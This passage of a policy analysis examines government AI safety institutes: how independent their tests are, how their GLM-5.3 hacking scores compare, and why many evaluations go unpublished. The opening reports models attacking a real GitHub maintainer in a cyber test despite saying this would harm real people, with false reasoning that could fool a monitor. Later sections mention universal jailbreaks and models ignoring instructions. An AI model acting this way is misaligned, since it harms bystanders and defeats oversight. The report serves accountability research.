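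Mythos 5 was the clearest case, but six of the seven models in this part of the study, all except Opus 5.5, often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that doing so would harm real people. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch between the models' answers and their actions was clear in just three models. The models' reasoning mentioned harm in between 11% and 57% of attacking runs, depending on the model.

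Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that in Anthropic's own analysis, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays from one point in the transcript, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. Since all four started from the same situation, the gap suggests that Mythos 5 itself was a large part of the cause.

Anthropic also said that its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately, according to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. After an earlier incident of its own, however, Anthropic found that one of its monitors would probably have missed the model's conduct because the model's false reasoning made its actions look acceptable, according to Järviniemi and colleagues. The two statements concern different events and perhaps different monitors, but the earlier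 finding shows why motivated reasoning is a problem for anyone who relies on a model's written reasoning to catch misbehaviour.

### Changes to security

UK AISI no longer allows internet access by default in its cyber tests, and staff must now justify using it. The institute also began building controls over which parts of the internet an agent can reach. It planned monitoring that can block an agent's actions as they happen, and checks that a task can be solved by the intended route. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that the network controls and monitoring were still in progress in early August. An update on 1 October described completed changes and remaining work.

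The institute also looked for similar behaviour in older tests. By the time of its first report, it had scanned about 40,000 past transcripts, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. The institute gave transcripts of the incident to METR for an independent review.

Mathur reported that by December, UK AISI was running its hardest cyber range, Zero Energy, without internet access. The misconfiguration in that test therefore gave the models extra access only to other parts of the simulation.

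## How much independent evidence the reports add

The institutes' reports give an outsider's view of a developer's model, much as METR's review was meant to do for UK AISI's July incident. But the institutes can depend on a developer or on their own government in ways that affect what they find and publish.

### What independence consists of

An evaluator may choose its own tasks but still need a company's permission to run them. The table compares two tests from 2026, one of a closed model and one of an open-weight model, on six separate aspects of independence.

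| | UK AISI's test of GPT-5.5 | CAISI's test of GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Who grants access? | OpenAI, voluntarily | Nobody, since anyone can download the model |
| Who supplies the tasks? | UK AISI, but OpenAI supplied the malicious requests for the jailbreak test | CAISI for some, outside researchers for others |
| Who does the elicitation? | UK AISI | CAISI, with Z.ai's recommended settings |
| Who holds the records? | UK AISI | CAISI |
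| Who decides on publication? | UK AISI, though it relies on OpenAI for future access | CAISI and the US administration |
| Who pays and directs? | The British government | The US Department of Commerce |

The institutes depend on developers most for access. For o1, they had to accept an incomplete version and a short testing period. Testing GLM-5.2 required no permission, so CAISI could run the model on servers it controlled. Irregular also hosted the model for its own evaluation, *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*.

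A company that supplies the test requests influences which harms the test covers. OpenAI supplied the requests for the GPT-5.5 test, but this probably did little to bias the result in its favour, because UK AISI's jailbreak worked on every request. If the jailbreak had failed, readers would have had more reason to ask how OpenAI chose the requests. UK AISI also built its tests of Claude's behaviour on Petri, a framework from Claude's developer, Anthropic, but Petri's code is public, so the institute could inspect and change it.

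An evaluator that does its own elicitation is more independent but sometimes less accurate, because the developer usually knows its model better. For example, the institutes could not fully work around o1's trouble with calling tools, but OpenAI might have been able to fix it.

Both institutes held the records of their tests, which let them search old transcripts for cheating after the tests were over. Outsiders mostly cannot repeat these searches, so they have to trust the institute's reading of the transcripts rather than the developer's.

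An evaluator can be independent of companies without being independent of government. Cybernews' *DeepSeek popularity raises concerns* reported that Commerce Secretary Lutnick credited President Trump's AI Action Plan for CAISI's "groundbreaking evaluation of American vs. adversary AI". His department wants American AI to win, and it both pays for the evaluation and announces the result. This can affect which models CAISI tests and which results the public hears about, though it doesn't make a benchmark score false.

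The British institute has closer ties to the companies. AISI recruited leaders from DeepMind in its first months and has since announced partnerships with Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and research with Anthropic. These ties give it expertise and access that it could lose by publishing harsh results. It has still published some, including the jailbreak of GPT-5.5 and the attacks by GPT-6 Astra and Mythos 5.

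### The reports beside the developers' own accounts

OpenAI's system card for o1 compared the model with OpenAI's earlier models. The institutes added results on private tasks and a comparison with Anthropic's upgraded Sonnet.

Unlike the joint report, the card included tests by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, of whether o1 would secretly work against its instructions. It also rated the model's risk in persuasion and in biological and chemical weapons, where the British institute withheld its findings. Both documents covered hacking. OpenAI rated that risk as low, which fits o1's failure on the hardest Cybench tasks.

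For Claude Mythos Preview, the developer and the institutes tested different parts of an attack. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic had the model search for unknown security flaws. The company was most worried by the model's ability to turn flaws into building blocks for an exploit and combine these into a complete attack. UK AISI tested whether the model could take over a whole simulated network.

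The institutes' results support Anthropic's claim of a large advance, but they also show that the advance was only partly unique to Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview clearly led GPT-5.5 at writing exploits in CAISI's ExploitBench results, but GPT-5.5 was about as good within weeks on UK AISI's expert-level tasks and on The Last Ones. Readers could not have learned about GPT-5.5's similar performance from Anthropic's account alone.

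UK AISI's report on GPT-5.5 described a universal jailbreak, a finding that OpenAI had a commercial reason to play down. UK AISI could not check the final version of the safeguards, so its report is independent evidence that the weakness existed, but not that it was fixed.

The accounts of these three models don't contradict each other on any of these points, but this is weak agreement because the institutes and the developers rarely ran the same test on the same version. A system card can also repeat an institute's finding, as OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 did with vulnerabilities that UK AISI had found, and the finding should then be counted as one observation rather than two.

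### Effects on releases and safeguards

There is no public evidence that a published report from either institute stopped or delayed a release. The joint reports on Sonnet and o1 came out after the models did. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to selected defenders, but Cheng and colleagues attribute that decision to the company's own testing. Z.ai also made its own decision to hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it tested the model and strengthened its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

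The evidence of an effect on safeguards is much better. OpenAI updated GPT-5.5's safeguards after UK AISI found the jailbreak, though this is UK AISI's own account. The institute has also described its continuing work with Anthropic and OpenAI to secure their models. In July 2026 it reported early lessons from attacking the internal monitors that AI companies use to watch their agents.

Developers have confirmed some of this influence. In September 2025, OpenAI wrote that CAISI had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user, and that OpenAI had fixed them within one business day. The same month, Anthropic wrote that it had restructured part of its safeguards because government testers had found a universal jailbreak. Both companies benefit from appearing cooperative, but their statements are more credible because they also admit weaknesses in their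 own products.

In all these cases, an institute privately told the developer what it had found, and the developer changed a safeguard as a result. The institutes published their findings later or not at all. The published reports may add pressure on developers to make such repairs, but this effect is hard to separate from that of the private findings.

### Six assessments of GLM-5.3

GLM-5.3 is a good test of whether evaluators agree, because its weights are public and several organisations have measured its hacking ability. Japan's AI Safety Institute, part of the government-backed Information-technology Promotion Agency, published its assessment on 30 October 2026. The scores from Z.ai, CAISI and the Japanese institute appear in a Japanese news report, *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (日本時事新聞, 2026). Anthropic's counts come from *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China,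 open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026).

| Evaluator | Position | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | Developer | ExploitBench | About 8.70 of 16 points |
| CAISI | US government | ExploitBench, best of three attempts | About 9.8 of 16 points |
| Japan's AI Safety Institute | Japanese government | ExploitBench, one attempt | 8.34 of 16 points |
| Anthropic | Competitor | ExploitBench, 410 attempts | 50 complete exploits (12%) |
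| Irregular | Security firm | 13 multi-stage attack scenarios | 3 completed at least once |
| Epoch AI | Research organisation | Index of cyber ability | 6–7 months behind closed models |

In ExploitBench, the model submits its attack code to a grading tool, which runs the code and records how much control the attack gained. Arbitrary code execution earns all 16 points.

The Japanese institute's first result was badly wrong. GLM-5.3 averaged 0.61 points, while its predecessor GLM-5.2 averaged 2.80. According to the records, GLM-5.3 had never called the grading tool in 32 of the 41 tasks, so any working exploit in those tasks would have scored zero. The institute then changed three settings at once, mainly so that the model would keep its earlier reasoning from one step to the next. GLM-5.3's score rose to 8.34 and GLM-5.2's to 3.37.

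When the institute found GLM-5.3's low score, others had already reported that the model was good at attacks. An evaluator who re-examines only surprising results will tend to agree with everyone else. In this case the fault was real, and any careful evaluator would have rejected the first score. But the institute could not tell how much each setting had contributed, and it reran only the two GLM models. GLM-5.3's lead over Claude Opus 4.8, which had scored 5.22, is therefore less certain than its lead over GLM-5.2.

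After the correction, the results are consistent with each other. CAISI should have the highest score because it counted the best of three attempts. For example, a model that fully exploits a flaw in 20% of attempts will do so at least once in three attempts about 49% of the time. The Japanese score for GLM-5.2 is 21.0% of the maximum, and CAISI reported 21.4% in July.

The Japanese institute saw arbitrary code execution in seven of its 41 attempts. At Anthropic's rate of 12%, it would have seen about five, and chance could easily produce a difference of two. This comparison assumes that Anthropic's "end-to-end exploits" meet the same standard. The reports also support Z.ai's own score, but not the impression that DeepSeek's selection of benchmarks gave of V4 Pro.

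Anthropic counted 56 complete exploits in 410 attempts for Mythos Preview, six more than for GLM-5.3. That difference is smaller than its standard error of about 2.3 percentage points. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview about four months before Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, so Anthropic's results on this benchmark are consistent with CAISI's estimate of a four-month lag.

### Exploits and longer attacks

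Irregular ran harder tests, in which a model must choose a route, carry out steps that depend on each other and recover when one fails. According to Help Net Security, in the three scenarios GLM-5.3 completed, it started from one compromised application, reached internal services and coordinated work on several machines. This was Irregular's best result for an open-weight model.

The leading closed models did much better. The Straits Times reported that GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a separate assessment. Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* reports a result of 12 out of 12 for closed models in another. The sets of scenarios differed, so these figures don't give an exact gap, but the difference between three of 13 and nine of ten is too large to be mostly chance.

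The Wilson interval for three of 13 is also wide, about 8% to 50%. A count of scenarios "completed at least once" means little without the number of attempts, because every extra attempt gives the model another chance to succeed.

GLM-5.3 therefore seems close to the best closed models of the spring at writing exploits, but further behind at carrying out long attacks. UK AISI had found the same pattern in GLM-5.2. This pattern could also explain part of why CAISI estimated a shorter lag than Barry did using Epoch AI's index, which may weight the two abilities differently. Irregular had first seen this kind of progress in GPT-5.2, which was released eight months before GLM-5.3. That gap is compatible with both estimates.

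The evaluators also agree about misuse. GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's attack tasks. Fasano and colleagues, who work for Anthropic, used simple techniques to get past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. Anthropic has an interest in showing that a competitor's open model is dangerous, but Irregular's result supports the same conclusion.

Z.ai, which developed GLM-5.3, and its competitor Anthropic both had reason to present the model as powerful, Z.ai to promote it and Anthropic to argue that open release was risky. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if they had opposite reasons to exaggerate, as a developer and its competitor usually do. This makes the two government scores particularly useful.

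### Shared tools and shared errors

Four of the six assessments used ExploitBench, so they share its weaknesses. The vulnerabilities it tests are all publicly known, and GLM-5.3 may have learned about them in training, as the Japanese institute warned. This is a serious concern because, in Irregular's separate tests, GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory after Irregular told it not to, and reached the correct answer that way.

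The effect of shared errors has a simple formula. Suppose k evaluators make errors of the same typical size, and the correlation between any two of these errors is ρ. The average of their results is then as precise as the average of

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

fully independent results. Four evaluators with a correlation of 0.8 are worth about 1.2 independent ones, and with a correlation of 0.2 they are worth 2.5. Nobody has measured the correlation for ExploitBench. But if memorised exploits raise every evaluator's score, a fifth evaluator with the same benchmark would add very little.

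Anthropic provided a better check on whether GLM-5.3 was relying on memorised reports of known flaws. Its researchers worked with the model to look for unknown flaws, and in one session the model found several in a browser's JavaScript engine. It combined them into an attack that could read files from the computer of anyone who opened a malicious web page. Memorisation cannot easily explain this result, but because people took part, it is weaker evidence of what GLM-5.3 can do alone.

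Shared software causes a similar problem. Other institutes and developers can use UK AISI's Inspect, so a mistake in it could distort the results of everyone who uses it in the same way. But because the code is public, outsiders can find and correct its faults.

The organisations also overlap. UK AISI has used METR's tasks and its method for measuring time horizons, and Irregular, UK AISI's partner in the study of token budgets, also tests models for developers. The same conclusion from UK AISI, METR and Irregular therefore does not amount to three independent confirmations. Firms that work for developers could also lose customers by criticising their models, though Irregular's criticism of GLM-5.3 was of a model it could test without the developer giving it access.

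A joint report by the two institutes can contain more than one independent measurement, because they often divide the tests between them. In the o1 report, their separate cyber tests gave different rankings. In UK AISI and CAISI's assessment of Kimi K3, ExploitBench and The Last Ones measured different abilities. But the institutes wrote one interpretation of both results, so readers cannot tell whether each would have reached it alone.

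The separate reports on GLM-5.2, in which AISI and CAISI agreed about the model's cyber ability, are stronger evidence for this reason.

### What government evaluators can add

Private tasks are the institutes' clearest advantage over reviewers who only have public benchmarks, even though outsiders cannot check those tasks.

The institutes can also test closed models with their system-level safeguards switched off. If an ordinary researcher paid for access to GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's cyber classifiers would block some requests, and the researcher could not tell whether the model had failed a task because it lacked the ability or because a request was blocked. Only the developer, or someone the developer trusts, can test the model without the classifiers, so the institutes lose some independence by relying on the developer for access.

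Government expertise is most useful for judging what a test result means outside the test. The National Cyber Security Centre, for example, could draw on its knowledge of real British networks when it commented on the Zero Energy results. A developer's staff may know more about the model, but they see fewer of the networks an attacker would target.

### Criticism and defence

The most serious published objection to UK AISI is still the Ada Lovelace Institute's, that it relies on companies to give it access voluntarily. UK AISI replied that companies were cooperating. Its record since 2024 supports that reply, because it has gained early access to several important models and published unfavourable findings about them. But a company with a worrying model could still refuse access, and outsiders might not know.

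Critics of CAISI mainly object to its choice of comparisons. Cybernews, for example, questioned the cost comparison between DeepSeek's V3.1 and GPT-5-mini. CAISI had defended the pairing in its report, writing that the two were in a "similar performance class", and GPT-5-mini was significantly cheaper on 11 of 13 benchmarks. This is a good answer for a buyer who wants that level of performance, but it does not address the broader complaint that the government chooses which countries' models CAISI examines in public.

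The strongest praise for UK AISI comes from Obsolete, which commended the institute's openness about the July incident. That disclosure is better evidence of independence than another unfavourable finding about a company would be, because UK AISI had its own reputation to protect.

Other evaluators have also begun to use the institutes' results. The Japanese institute compared its score for GLM-5.3 with CAISI's, and Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic cited CAISI's assessment to support their own. Anthropic had an obvious reason to cite a finding that suited its argument. The Japanese comparison is more valuable because the institute explained why its method differed from CAISI's and published its failed first attempt, which shows how much a few settings changed the score.

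## What keeps evaluations from being published

The Japanese institute could compare its GLM-5.3 score with CAISI's only because CAISI had published its own. Both CAISI and UK AISI have tested many more models than they have reported on by name.

### The size of the gap

On 5 May 2026 NIST announced that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased advanced models. By then CAISI had published five reports on named models. Two were the joint reports it published in 2024 as US AISI, and the other three covered DeepSeek's 2025 models, Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

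This ratio is rough because NIST did not define an evaluation. It wrote of "more than 40 such evaluations" straight after describing tests under agreements with developers. Read literally, the total leaves out the Chinese models, which CAISI could test without an agreement. In that case, CAISI had published only two of the 40, or 5%. If every model that was the main subject of a report counts as one evaluation, the share rises to 17.5%, because the 2025 report covered three DeepSeek models. The share would be higher still if benchmark runs on comparison models also count, since CAISI used results from 35 models for its V4 Pro report. Unless such runs make up much of the total, CAISI has kept most of its evaluations private.

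CAISI has published three more reports since May, on GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, but no newer total appears to have followed.

By December 2025, UK AISI had tested over 30 advanced models and, by its own account, had shared the results mainly within government and with AI companies. Its evaluation reports had named only five models as their main subjects: the upgraded Sonnet, o1 and the three Claude models in the sabotage tests. It said publicly that it was changing course because people need data on AI progress to cope with its effects. In 2026 it published named results for Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5, Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra, among others. It has not said how many models it tested that year, so outsiders cannot calculate what share it still keeps private.

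### Forms of disclosure

The institutes have more options than a full report or silence.

| Form | Example | What readers learn |
|---|---|---|
| Report on a named model | The joint report on o1 | Scores, methods and known faults |
| Report on anonymous models | UK AISI's results for "Red", "Purple" and three others in May 2024 | What leading models could do, but not which product had which weakness |
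| Pooled trend | The Frontier AI Trends Report | The speed of progress across developers |
| Comparison column in a report on another model | GPT-5.5's scores in CAISI's report on V4 Pro | Benchmark scores with little discussion |
| Passage in a developer's system card | UK AISI's findings of vulnerabilities in GPT-5.6 | What the developer chose to include |
| Nothing | CAISI's apparent test of an Anthropic model days before the export controls | At most, that a test took place |

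All six model reports that CAISI has published since December 2024, including the joint assessment of Kimi K3, are mainly about a Chinese model. NIST's list of 24 November 2026 contains no exceptions. The list is incomplete, since it omits the Kimi K2 Thinking report, but the press would almost certainly have covered a CAISI report on a closed American model. CAISI has used American models in posts about its methods, such as the one on agent hijacking, but the purpose of those posts was not to assess the models.

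Closed American models appear in the six reports as reference points. CAISI's score for Mythos Preview's ability to attack a browser engine, for example, is published only in the report on GLM-5.2. That report does not say whether CAISI found other problems with Mythos Preview or whether Anthropic fixed them.

This pattern has ordinary explanations. The AI Action Plan directs CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese frontier models, as CAISI noted when it announced its DeepSeek results. The centre's task list on NIST's website also calls for assessments of American systems but doesn't mention publishing them. CAISI can also download most of the Chinese models without asking anyone. In June 2026 the administration reportedly stopped CAISI from publishing, but that decision cannot have started the pattern, which began about eight months earlier, in September 2025.

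### What the agreements with developers reveal

Both institutes need a developer's consent to test a closed model before release. CAISI's careers page still describes company participation as voluntary after the centre's change of name. The terms of a developer's consent could therefore determine what the public sees.

In the May 2026 announcement, NIST described new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow testing before and after release, joint research and testing in classified environments. NIST said the agreements were meant to share information, encourage voluntary product improvements and inform the government about AI capabilities, but it did not list informing the public as a purpose. CAISI had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit its new instructions, but NIST did not say which terms had changed.

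The British announcements are no clearer. They briefly list the subjects of the work and contain no rule about publication. AISI describes its December 2025 memorandum with Google DeepMind as an agreement on research. Its May 2026 partnership with Microsoft covers evaluations of high-risk capabilities, tests of safeguards and research on how society can withstand harm from AI.

None of the announcements mentions a developer's right to review, delay or block a report, and none rules it out. Both joint reports of 2024 came out after the models were released. The institutes may have promised to stay silent until launch, or they may have needed a few more weeks to write. It seems less likely that developers can block unwelcome findings by UK AISI, since it published both its jailbreak of GPT-5.5 and the attacks by GPT-6 Astra.

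OpenAI and Anthropic have let both institutes test their models, and UK AISI has published critical reports on both companies' products. The companies' reluctance is therefore unlikely to be the only reason CAISI has not published reports on their models. CAISI's agreements may be stricter than UK AISI's, or its tests more sensitive, but it is at least as plausible that US government officials decided not to publish.

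Commercial secrecy is a stronger reason to withhold an evaluation before a model's release than after it. Competitors would learn from an unreleased model's score how far its developer had got, and perhaps when to expect the launch. Once the model is on sale, anyone can measure many of its capabilities themselves. But a company may use a model internally for months or never release it. If an institute publishes only after release, the public might never hear about such a model, even if the institute found it dangerous.

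Technical methods may remove some of the conflict. In March 2026 CAISI began working with OpenMined, a non-profit, on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*). Such methods could help an evaluator protect a company's secrets during a test, but they would not settle whether the evaluator may publish the score.

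### Hazardous details and private tasks

UK AISI withheld its biology findings from both joint reports. A detailed account of how a model helped someone recover a virus could help others do the same. Publishing a working jailbreak or an exploit for an unpatched flaw carries a similar risk.

This is a good reason to withhold methods and transcripts, but a weaker one for withholding every result. In the Trends Report, UK AISI published how much a model improved beginners' odds of writing a feasible virus-recovery protocol, without including a protocol. In October 2026 it assessed whether removing dangerous material from the training data of open-weight protein models works as a safeguard. AISI summarised the finding in one sentence, reporting that the method was effective and selective but that further training might undo it. That sentence gives readers important information about the safeguard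 and almost none about making a weapon.

Even a bare score can carry some risk, though. If an institute reports that jailbreaks succeed far more often on one product than on its rivals, an attacker knows which to choose. The standard compromise in computer security is coordinated disclosure, in which the person who finds a flaw tells the manufacturer first and publishes after a repair or a deadline. In September 2025, UK AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre examined how far the approach could be adapted to AI safeguards. UK AISI came close to this practice with the GPT-5.5 jailbreak, which it made public after OpenAI updated its safeguards.

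Keeping test questions private, as CAISI does with PortBench, is no obstacle to publishing the scores.

### Classified testing

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which gave several departments 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), America's electronic intelligence service, decides whether a model is capable enough to be a "covered frontier model".

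A developer can then choose to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order makes this access subject to "confidentiality", "intellectual-property protection" and "nondisclosure requirements", which is the most explicit limit on disclosure in any of these public documents. Agencies may share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The order does not require anyone to tell the public which models the government has tested or what it found.

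The order does not forbid CAISI to publish. It never mentions CAISI by name, and CAISI's task is to lead unclassified evaluations. NIST has only a consulting role in the new process, through the Secretary of Commerce. But the classified process covers cyber ability, which is also the main subject of most recent CAISI reports. If the most important cyber tests move to the NSA, CAISI could have less to publish.

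The administration has also been slow to publish its testing rules. It finished the voluntary framework for testing AI models in early August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026), but had still not released the text five weeks later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Keeping test questions secret makes cheating harder, but outsiders cannot tell whether the government follows its procedure unless they can read it.

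Iris Liu criticised the arrangement in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), mainly because the NSA director would have authority over both the standard and the decision whether a model meets it, with nobody outside to catch errors. She proposed that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, check the process. These centres already have secure facilities, and the rules on their outside work keep them from depending on AI developers for money. Liu acknowledged that another assessor would add time and cost.

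Her proposal would improve the quality of secret results, which matters if the government bases decisions on them. It would help the public much less, because they would have to trust two closed institutions instead of one.

### Time, staff and money

The June order's 30-day access period was 90 days in earlier drafts, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*. Thirty days is enough for a light round of automated tests and perhaps for full testing by experts, but it leaves little time to check the results and write them up before launch. A report can still be published after launch, as both joint reports were, so a short testing period explains late reports much better than it explains reports that are never published.

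CAISI's lack of money is probably a more lasting obstacle. The think tank IFP estimated the cost of everything the government has asked the centre to do. Monitoring AI and running evaluations would cost $13.7 million. Distributing findings, shaping international standards and coordinating with industry would cost another $10.2 million, slightly more than CAISI's whole annual budget of $10 million. Computing power, contractors and other staff would bring the total to as much as $84 million, about what the British institute receives.

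IFP was arguing for a larger CAISI, so it had a reason to avoid a low estimate. But even half its figure for distribution and coordination would take up half of CAISI's budget. Before publishing a report, staff have to read transcripts, check for cheating, remove hazardous details and explain the methods. A private briefing can skip some of that work. CAISI has few staff, so it has to choose between writing up an old test and running a new one.

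Turnover among CAISI's directors probably made publishing harder, though it is unclear whether it delayed any report. The administration removed one director, Collin Burns, after four days, according to SAN's *Third AI leader out in a year*. His successor, Chris Fall, took over in April 2026 and had resigned by mid-August.

Scarce resources do not explain which models get published reports, however. CAISI wrote a 21-page assessment of GLM-5.2 and ran several closed American models for comparison. A short separate report on one of those models would have taken little extra work.

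### The halt of June 2026

Officials including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments until the June order was in effect, according to The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026). The article is a weak source on its own because it wrongly states that CAISI had published more than 40 evaluations, when CAISI had only completed that many. But Transformer also reported that the administration had stopped publication, and Republican senator Ted Budd soon acted on the same understanding.

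On 30 June Budd wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, asking that CAISI resume releasing its findings (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The evidence for a halt is therefore good, but the instruction does not appear to be public, and its exact scope is unknown.

CAISI released its GLM-5.2 assessment on 17 July, about five weeks after the first report of the halt. The document is dated 8 July, so CAISI finished it nine days before release. Either the halt had ended by 17 July or it did not apply to this kind of report. Budd's letter may have helped, but no public evidence shows that it did.

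The halt seems to have affected publication more than testing. Two people familiar with CAISI's work told Transformer in July that the centre was still testing frontier models and doing research. If they were right, the number of unpublished evaluations has probably grown since May.

A result can be missing because no test was run. Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, complained in a letter to the Commerce Department on 13 August that CAISI no longer published results on Chinese censorship. He was right that it had published none for the latest models. CAISI may be withholding those results, or it may have stopped running the test. Only CAISI could settle this, for example by listing the subjects it tests for each model.

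Nobody appears to have reported a similar instruction to UK AISI. It is also part of a government department, so ministers could presumably limit what it releases. But its published output grew in 2026, while CAISI's remained narrow.

### The arguments for withholding and for publishing

A safety test often serves its purpose without being published, as it did when CAISI found flaws in ChatGPT Agent and OpenAI fixed them. Publishing those flaws before the fix would have put users at risk. This is a convincing reason to keep a flaw confidential until the developer has fixed it. After that, customers still have reason to know how serious the flaw was and whether anyone checked the fix.

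A second concern is that a company may refuse to hand over its next model if the last test led to embarrassing headlines, leaving the government knowing less than before. The best evidence against this is that UK AISI published the Astra attacks in September 2026 and results for OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra in December, so OpenAI had evidently not cut it off. Other companies may be less tolerant, though, and the published reports wouldn't show whether a developer had quietly refused access.

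One argument for publishing evaluations is that it helps evaluators find errors. When the Japanese institute got an implausibly low score for GLM-5.3, 0.61 out of 16, other evaluators' published results gave it a reason to suspect its own setup. If the score had been classified, it might have gone unchallenged. Governments can also compare results privately with allies and developers, as the two institutes do, but those groups are small, use some of the same tools and may want to avoid embarrassing each other.

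Unlike full secrecy, selective publication is also misleading. Suppose an institute evaluates 40 models and publishes five reports, none describing a severe flaw. If it chose the five at random, the Wilson interval for the share of severely flawed models would run from 0% to about 43%. If it chose them for other reasons, all of the other 35 models, or 87.5% of the total, could have severe flaws. CAISI's choice since 2024 has plainly not been random, so readers can't use its reports to draw conclusions about the models it left out.

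Budd (2026) argued for publication on economic grounds, saying that more research by CAISI's experts would strengthen American developers of models and benchmarks. His office's summary of the letter also stresses CAISI's role in finding risks in Chinese models. The administration could satisfy much of this argument by publishing reports on Chinese models alone, as it has done. People who want to know whether American products are safe need a different argument, based on the public's interest in the risks it may face.

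Not all developers favor secrecy. Whitford (2026) reported in *Transparency concerns plague AI assessment work in US* that in July 2026 both technology companies and policy groups were worried about the government's lack of openness about how it was influencing the release of frontier models. A company can want its own scores kept confidential and still want to know which standard the government will apply to it.

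As a modest compromise, each institute could list the released models it has tested, with the dates, the subjects of the tests and a reason for withholding any result. The list would not reveal hazardous methods or launch plans. It would show how much testing goes unpublished, and whether the institutes publish results for some countries' or companies' models more readily than for others. It would not show whether a withheld result was alarming, so it could supplement reports but not replace them.

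### What changed in law and policy in 2026

The June order added a classified channel for American cyber tests and left participation voluntary. It explicitly gives agencies no authority to require a licence or prior approval for a new model. The government can therefore learn more than before, but it gains no general power to act on what it learns and does not have to publish any of it.

The White House accord of 29 September adds a different kind of outside scrutiny. Trump signed it with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia. The law firm Arnold & Porter describes four layers: controls on the model, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the company's board. The auditor reports to the committee. The firm's summary mentions no duty to report to the public, so the accord could produce a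 lot of new evidence that outsiders never see.

The accord is voluntary, but it may acquire some legal force. Arnold & Porter noted that regulators could act against a company for deceptive practices if it broke its commitments, and that the signatories wrote that turning the steps into law might make sense over time. A deceptive-practices case could make some audit results public, but only after something had gone wrong.

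Renaming CAISI as CAISSI had no direct effect on publication. The order that renamed it also requires Kratsios to propose a legal definition of "super intelligence" by late November, which Congress could use to change the scope of existing laws. According to Arnold & Porter, the order leaves open whether this proposal will be public.

The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October, may matter more. It will oversee the government's dealings with AI developers and report directly to the president and his chief of staff, according to Republic World's *Trump Announces Creation of Super Intelligence Force*. CAISI's task list still describes the centre as industry's "primary point of contact" for testing, so the two roles overlap. None of the force's four named leaders comes from the Commerce Department. If the force takes over decisions about tests, CAISI's scientists will probably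 have less say in which evaluations are published.

Proposals to strengthen CAISI by law mainly address its authority and resources. The AI Security and Innovation Act would write its duties into statute. *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, published by the Federation of American Scientists, argued that CAISI lacked the money and powers to evaluate the most advanced threats independently. A legal basis would make it harder for an administration to abolish the centre or quickly redirect it, but would not by itself get any reports published. The NSA, for example, has a firm legal basis and publishes little of what it learns.

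UK AISI still has no regulatory powers. In October 2026 it published its view of the technical practices that AI developers most urgently need, which it presented as something to pursue with industry. Legal powers to demand access would free it from relying on companies' goodwill, so developers would lose their strongest means of pressing it not to publish. Ministers could still press it not to publish. To protect publication from both kinds of pressure, a law in either country would need to require a report within a fixed time after a model's release and list the only grounds on which the institute could withhold part of it.
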